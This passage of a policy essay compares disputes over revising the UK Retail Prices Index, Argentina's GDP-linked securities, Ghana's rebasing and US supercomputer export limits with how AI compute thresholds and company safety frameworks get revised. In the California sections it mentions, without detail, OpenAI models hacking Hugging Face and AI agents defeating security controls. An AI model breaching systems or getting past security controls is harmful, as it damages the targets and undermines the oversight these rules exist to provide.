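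The gap between the formulas depends on how scattered the price changes are. If one price rises by 10% and another falls by 10%, Jevons is about half a point below Carli. If they move by 20%, it is two points below. In 2010 the ONS widened the range of clothing whose prices its staff collected, as a routine improvement. The recorded price changes became more scattered, and the gap between the RPI and the CPI due to the formula rose from about 0.5 points a year to about 0.9. A House of Lords committee estimated that the clothing change added 0.3 points a year to the RPI, according to Wired-Gov's *Retail Price Index must be fixed, says Lords Committee* (2019). If that continues until 2030, the change will have raised the RPI by about 6%.

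### Keeping a known error

By 2012 Britain was the only one of 28 European countries still using the Carli formula in a national price index. American statisticians had switched most of their index to geometric averages in 1999, after the Boskin commission's report. Britain's National Statistician consulted on three ways of dropping Carli from the Retail Prices Index (RPI) and on the option of doing nothing. Most respondents supported leaving the index alone. In January 2013 she announced that she would not choose Carli for a new index but would keep it in the RPI, because bondholders and others relied on the index's continuity.

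That March the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the ONS, removed the RPI's status as a National Statistic, the official mark of quality. Holgate quotes the Authority's assessment that the index did not comply with the statisticians' code of practice. The ONS continued to publish the index every month.

The consultation had favoured pension funds and bond traders, who follow index formulas, over commuters, who don't. The Lords committee estimated that holders of index-linked gilts gained about £1 billion a year from the 2010 change, while rail passengers and students paid more. An advisory committee of statisticians and users had thought that replacing the Carli formula would balance these competing needs better. The government also gained, because in 2011 it moved benefits and public pensions to the lower CPI but kept charging student loan interest by the higher RPI, which the Lords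 called "index shopping".

Some informed people still defended the RPI. Courtney (2016), in *Consumer Price Indices in the UK*, argued that it was as good an index as anyone could get for adjusting wages and pensions, and that it differed from the CPI mainly because the CPI was too low. The Trades Union Congress called the case against the formula "not robust" and wanted the RPI's official status restored. Union members' pay and pensions would grow more slowly without the RPI, but the unions had a valid argument about clothing. Simon Briscoe told the Lords' Economic Affairs Committee that the index was fundamentally fine and that the trouble came from poorly made changes in 2010 to how clothing prices were measured.

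Undoing the clothing change would have been a smaller correction, and the Lords thought the Authority had a duty at least to request one. But it would not have changed the formula or fixed the index's other defects, such as its exclusion of the richest 4% of households. In ONS (2019), statisticians replied that every unweighted formula has limitations but that Carli's are more serious. International practice supports them, since nearly every other country had dropped Carli. Defenders of the RPI showed that no formula is perfect but were less able to explain why those countries had dropped this one.

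### The change due in 2030

In February 2019 the Authority's board decided to bring the methods of the CPIH, a version of the CPI that includes homeowners' housing costs, into the RPI. It also asked the government to let it eventually stop publishing the RPI. Norgrove (2019), a letter from the Authority's chairman, gives the continued widespread use of the index, even after it lost its official status, as one reason for the change of mind.

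The Authority couldn't make the change alone. Gilts (UK government bonds) issued before July 2002, the last of which matures in 2030, let holders demand early repayment if a fundamental change to the RPI harmed them, so Parliament had given the Chancellor, the finance minister, a veto over such changes. The veto applied only to changes that lowered the index or otherwise hurt these bondholders, and the National Statistician told the board that treating increases and reductions differently was a form of bias. In November 2020 the Chancellor refused to allow the change before 2030 and refused to compensate anyone for it afterwards.

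Pension funds for the staff of BT, Marks and Spencer, and Ford went to court over the planned change to RPI, which would lower RPI inflation by about one percentage point a year. They had bought RPI-linked gilts to match the pensions they owed, and said the change had cut the value of such gilts by £90 billion to £100 billion. Pensioners with RPI-linked pensions would lose an estimated 4% to 9% of their lifetime benefits, and women would lose more because they live longer on average.

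Holgate rejected every part of the claim in September 2022. He held that Parliament had asked the Authority to protect the quality of statistics and had not authorised it to weigh one group's gains against another's. He also held that the RPI would not cease to exist in 2030, so a clause in newer gilts providing for a replacement index would not apply. The funds announced in BT Pension Scheme's *RPI Judicial Review update* (2022) that the judge had refused permission to appeal and that they would not ask the Court of Appeal for it.

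The funds' losses were real. The Lords committee described the bondholders' extra income as an unwarranted windfall, but that description fits only those who already held gilts in 2010. Anyone who bought one in 2015 knew about the flaw and probably paid more because of it. Still, these losses are an argument for compensation, not for continuing to publish a wrong number that also made students and commuters pay too much. The judge was right to treat compensation and correcting the index as separate decisions. The mistake was the delay after 2013, while the government kept selling gilts linked to an index that its own statisticians had rejected.

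### Argentina's growth-linked securities

When Argentina restructured its defaulted debt in 2005, it offered investors securities linked to economic growth. The securities paid out for any year in which GDP was above a schedule in the contract and had also grown faster than the schedule. For 2013, the required growth was about 3.2%.

Official monthly data, based on 1993 prices, showed that the economy grew by 4.9% that year. In March 2014 the government changed the base year from 1993 to 2004 and announced growth of 3.0%, a rate at which it owed the holders nothing.

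The contract allowed for a new base year by requiring the schedule to be multiplied by the ratio of GDP in new prices to GDP in old prices. Argentina argued for a single ratio, which left the required growth at 3.2%. The investors argued for a separate ratio for each year. If the ratio was 1.5 for 2012 and 1.473 for 2013, scheduled values of 100 and 103.2 for those years would become 150 and 152, and the required growth would fall to 1.3%. Actual growth of 3.0% would meet that requirement but not Argentina's. With a separate ratio for each year, changing the base year does not affect whether a payment is due.

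In April 2023 Judge Simon Picken of the High Court in London accepted the investors' reading, which left Argentina liable for about €1.3 billion across all the euro securities. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2024. The investors had been promised payments according to the old measure, and Argentina's reading would have let it avoid paying by changing that measure. The change of base may well have improved the statistics, since prices from 1993 were twenty years out of date, the International Monetary Fund had been pressing Argentina to fix its GDP figures, and 3.0% was probably closer to the truth than 4.9%. Argentina had also not published a full-year 2013 GDP figure in 1993 prices, so the experts had to work out what it would have been.

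### Ghana's 60%

Even a sound, honest revision can change how others treat a country. In November 2010 Ghana's statistical service moved its base year from 1993 to 2006, and measured GDP rose by about 60%. The old figures gave too little weight to industries that had grown since 1993, such as mobile phones and banking, and the new ones drew on better surveys. The revision did not make Ghanaians richer, but it raised measured income per person above the World Bank's line for a lower-middle-income country, about $1,000 a year, and the Bank reclassified Ghana the following July.

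Ghana's upward revision of GDP also lowered every ratio with GDP in the denominator. If a government collects taxes worth 20 and owes 40 when GDP is 100, raising GDP to 160 cuts the tax ratio from 20% to 12.5% and the debt ratio from 40% to 25%. Ghana now looked like a country that taxed too little and could afford to borrow more, but it had a weaker claim to the cheapest loans. The government stood to both gain and lose from the revision, which makes manipulation less likely. Economists who study African statistics, such as Morten Jerven in *Poor Numbers* (2013), criticised the long wait for the revision more than its result. Had Ghana updated its figures every five years, it would have crossed the income threshold in much smaller steps.

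### Supercomputers of the 1990s

In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of fast computers using a compute threshold that it revised repeatedly. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. A 1991 agreement with Japan treated any machine above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. From 1996, sellers needed a licence to export machines above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, or above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers there.

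Ordinary computers soon reached the export-control limits. In 1999 Apple ran an advertisement that showed tanks guarding its Power Mac G4 desktop and boasted that the US government classed the machine as a supercomputer. Computer makers lobbied for higher limits, and President Clinton and then President Bush raised them.

| Announced | Civilian limit (MTOPS) | Military limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
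| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The industry was right that the controls no longer worked, because a foreign buyer could get fast chips elsewhere or link dozens of permitted machines into one powerful system. A 1995 Stanford University study for the government had sensibly recommended setting the limit above the speeds the government could no longer control and below those that important military uses required. If there was no gap between the two, a limit was pointless. But in 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that officials had raised the limits without properly analyzing what rivals could do with the faster machines.

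After an American company sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Congress passed a law in 1997 that made the president wait 180 days after telling Congress before a higher notification limit took effect. The supercomputer threshold of 1991 and the notification limit of 2002 imply a doubling about every 13 months. At that rate, machines could become nearly 40% faster during the wait. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a measure that gave more weight to specialised processors than to the ordinary chips in linked desktops.

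Over time, the limit for computers only needed to be raised. Larger training runs are a reason to raise an AI threshold, but better methods are a reason to lower it, so whoever revises it needs the power to do either.

### Who can revise the AI thresholds

The EU and California gave this power to very different bodies.

| Measure | Who can change it | Who can stop the change |
|---|---|---|
| RPI | UK Statistics Authority | The Chancellor, until 2030, if it harms certain bondholders |
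| EU threshold of 10^25 | European Commission | The European Parliament or the Council |
| California threshold of 10^26 | The legislature | The governor, by veto |
| A company's own safety limits | The company | Nobody outside it |

The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that doesn't need a new law. The Commission must do so when better algorithms or more efficient hardware mean that the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. It must consult experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, then have three months to object and can extend this by another three. They can also revoke the power altogether. Because the Commission both enforces and revises the threshold, it might be tempted to choose one that suits its staffing, but it can act within a year and can raise or lower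 the threshold.

California twice considered letting a state agency update the measures in its AI legislation, and twice decided against it. The vetoed bill reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have had a state agency set compute thresholds by regulation. The bill's dollar amounts would have risen each year with inflation, so a price index would have helped decide which AI models the law covered. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have allowed the Attorney General to update the definition of a large developer by regulation every year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he could not have extended it to poorer or less advanced developers without a new law. Amendments that September removed this power and left the Department of Technology to advise the legislature.

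The department must weigh five things, which the California Department of Technology lists on its website:

- thresholds in federal law and international standards, aligning with a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes
- the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government
- whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will apply
- how simple it is to decide who is covered
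- whether outsiders can verify the answer

No available measure does well on all of these. Outsiders can't verify training compute, and test scores come too late for a developer to plan by. Research spending does better, though it gives little information about any particular model.

### California's 2026 review

The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027. It collected evidence through an online form and said it would review only responses submitted there before 1 June 2026. It reserved the right to publish every response with the sender's name, and told people not to include anything confidential. This procedure is open, but it is a poor way to learn about training compute, because developers keep secret the totals that would show whether 10^26 is still a sensible threshold.

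The deadline also fell before the year's most relevant events. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic revealed in December that most of its 2026 models were below the threshold. The department can consider both on its own initiative, because under the law it is meant to assess recent evidence. California's register of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no filing yet.

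Meanwhile, Governor Newsom started a second review. A September order, Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), cited AI agents defeating security controls and attempts to make bioweapons with AI. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting report, published on 18 November. The report proposes that the state set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's life, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors.

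The announcement doesn't mention the compute threshold, but the report apparently deals with who is covered. In *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026), a collection of reactions, the auditing nonprofit AVERI endorses the report's view that heavy research spending should make a company a large frontier developer whatever its revenue. This would cover a rich laboratory with no sales, which SB 53's revenue test misses. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, also welcomes the plan to fix the law's scope. All the reactions are favourable because the governor's office chose them.

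Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January, promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, verification and shutdown powers. The definitions may therefore change in 2027, but through an ordinary political fight over a larger bill. Everyone who lobbied over the revenue test in 2025 can do so again. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others warns that early choices, including which companies to cover, will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

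### How companies reword their own limits

Developers also set limits for themselves. In a typical safety framework, the company names a dangerous ability, describes the level at which it becomes unacceptable without better safeguards, and promises to add those safeguards first. The company also tests its own model against this description and can change the wording at any time.

When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as an ability that could cause severe harm and said it would handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology and media, told *Fortune* that this ignored people more exposed to manipulation, such as children. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any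 such change and remain more protective than the rival. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the revision dropped a commitment to test specially fine-tuned versions of its models.

That September, Google DeepMind added a limit for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, although OpenAI had dropped its persuasion category. Both companies had much the same evidence about persuasion, so at least one definition reflects the company's judgement more than the science. OpenAI's argument that the harm depends on how people use a model is reasonable, but it also applies to hacking, which OpenAI kept as a category.

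On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its third security level had to withstand, leaving out some employees with access to a model's parameters. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that level. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, criticised the change as a weakening of the requirement just before the old version would have applied.

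The larger change came in February 2026. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause if a model reached a limit before the matching safeguards were ready. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Kaplan told *Time* that stopping while competitors went ahead would help nobody. The company also said that tests were too imprecise to show whether a model had crossed some of the limits. In exchange, it promised regular public reports on risk.

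Chris Painter of METR welcomed the reports but worried that without a definite line, danger could rise gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. This is a strong worry because the company can always find that today's model is only a little riskier than yesterday's. Anthropic's reason about competitors is also valid, and the tests are imprecise. But a company that has to stop at a line has an incentive to find the tests inconclusive, so the same evidence would be more credible from someone else.

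SB 53 requires a large frontier developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This gives outsiders a record of each change but no chance to object before it takes effect.

### Designing a measure that can change

A fixed timetable makes it harder to time a revision to suit somebody. The ONS introduces a new basket of goods every year, and nobody takes it to court because everyone expects the change. If Argentina's contract had named the years in which the base would change, a new base in 2014 would have raised fewer suspicions. AI moves too fast for a yearly review to be enough, so the reviser should also be able to act early after an event such as the Hugging Face hack, and should publish its reasons when it does.

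The right length of notice depends on how long people's commitments last. Pension funds buy bonds that run for decades, so ten years' warning was generous but not absurd. A training run takes months, so six months' notice of a new compute threshold would probably be enough if the threshold applied only to runs that started afterwards. This condition would also prevent finished models from becoming illegal to release without new paperwork. A government facing an immediate danger would need emergency powers instead of a new definition.

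Publishing the old and new series side by side shows everyone the effect of a revision. For example, a regulator that planned to count synthetic data could list for one year which models each rule would cover. This would take little extra work if developers already itemised their compute, and it would show whether the revision added three companies or thirty before anyone had to comply.

The reviser should be a named body that gains nothing from the result and can move the figure in either direction. Britain's arrangement comes close, apart from the veto that protected one group of bondholders. California could meet most of this standard by letting the Department of Technology set the threshold within limits fixed by the legislature, say between 10^25 and 10^27, and by giving it the power to make companies report their compute totals in confidence. The legislature would still decide what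 duties covered companies have and whether small firms deserve relief, because statisticians have no special skill in deciding who should bear a cost.
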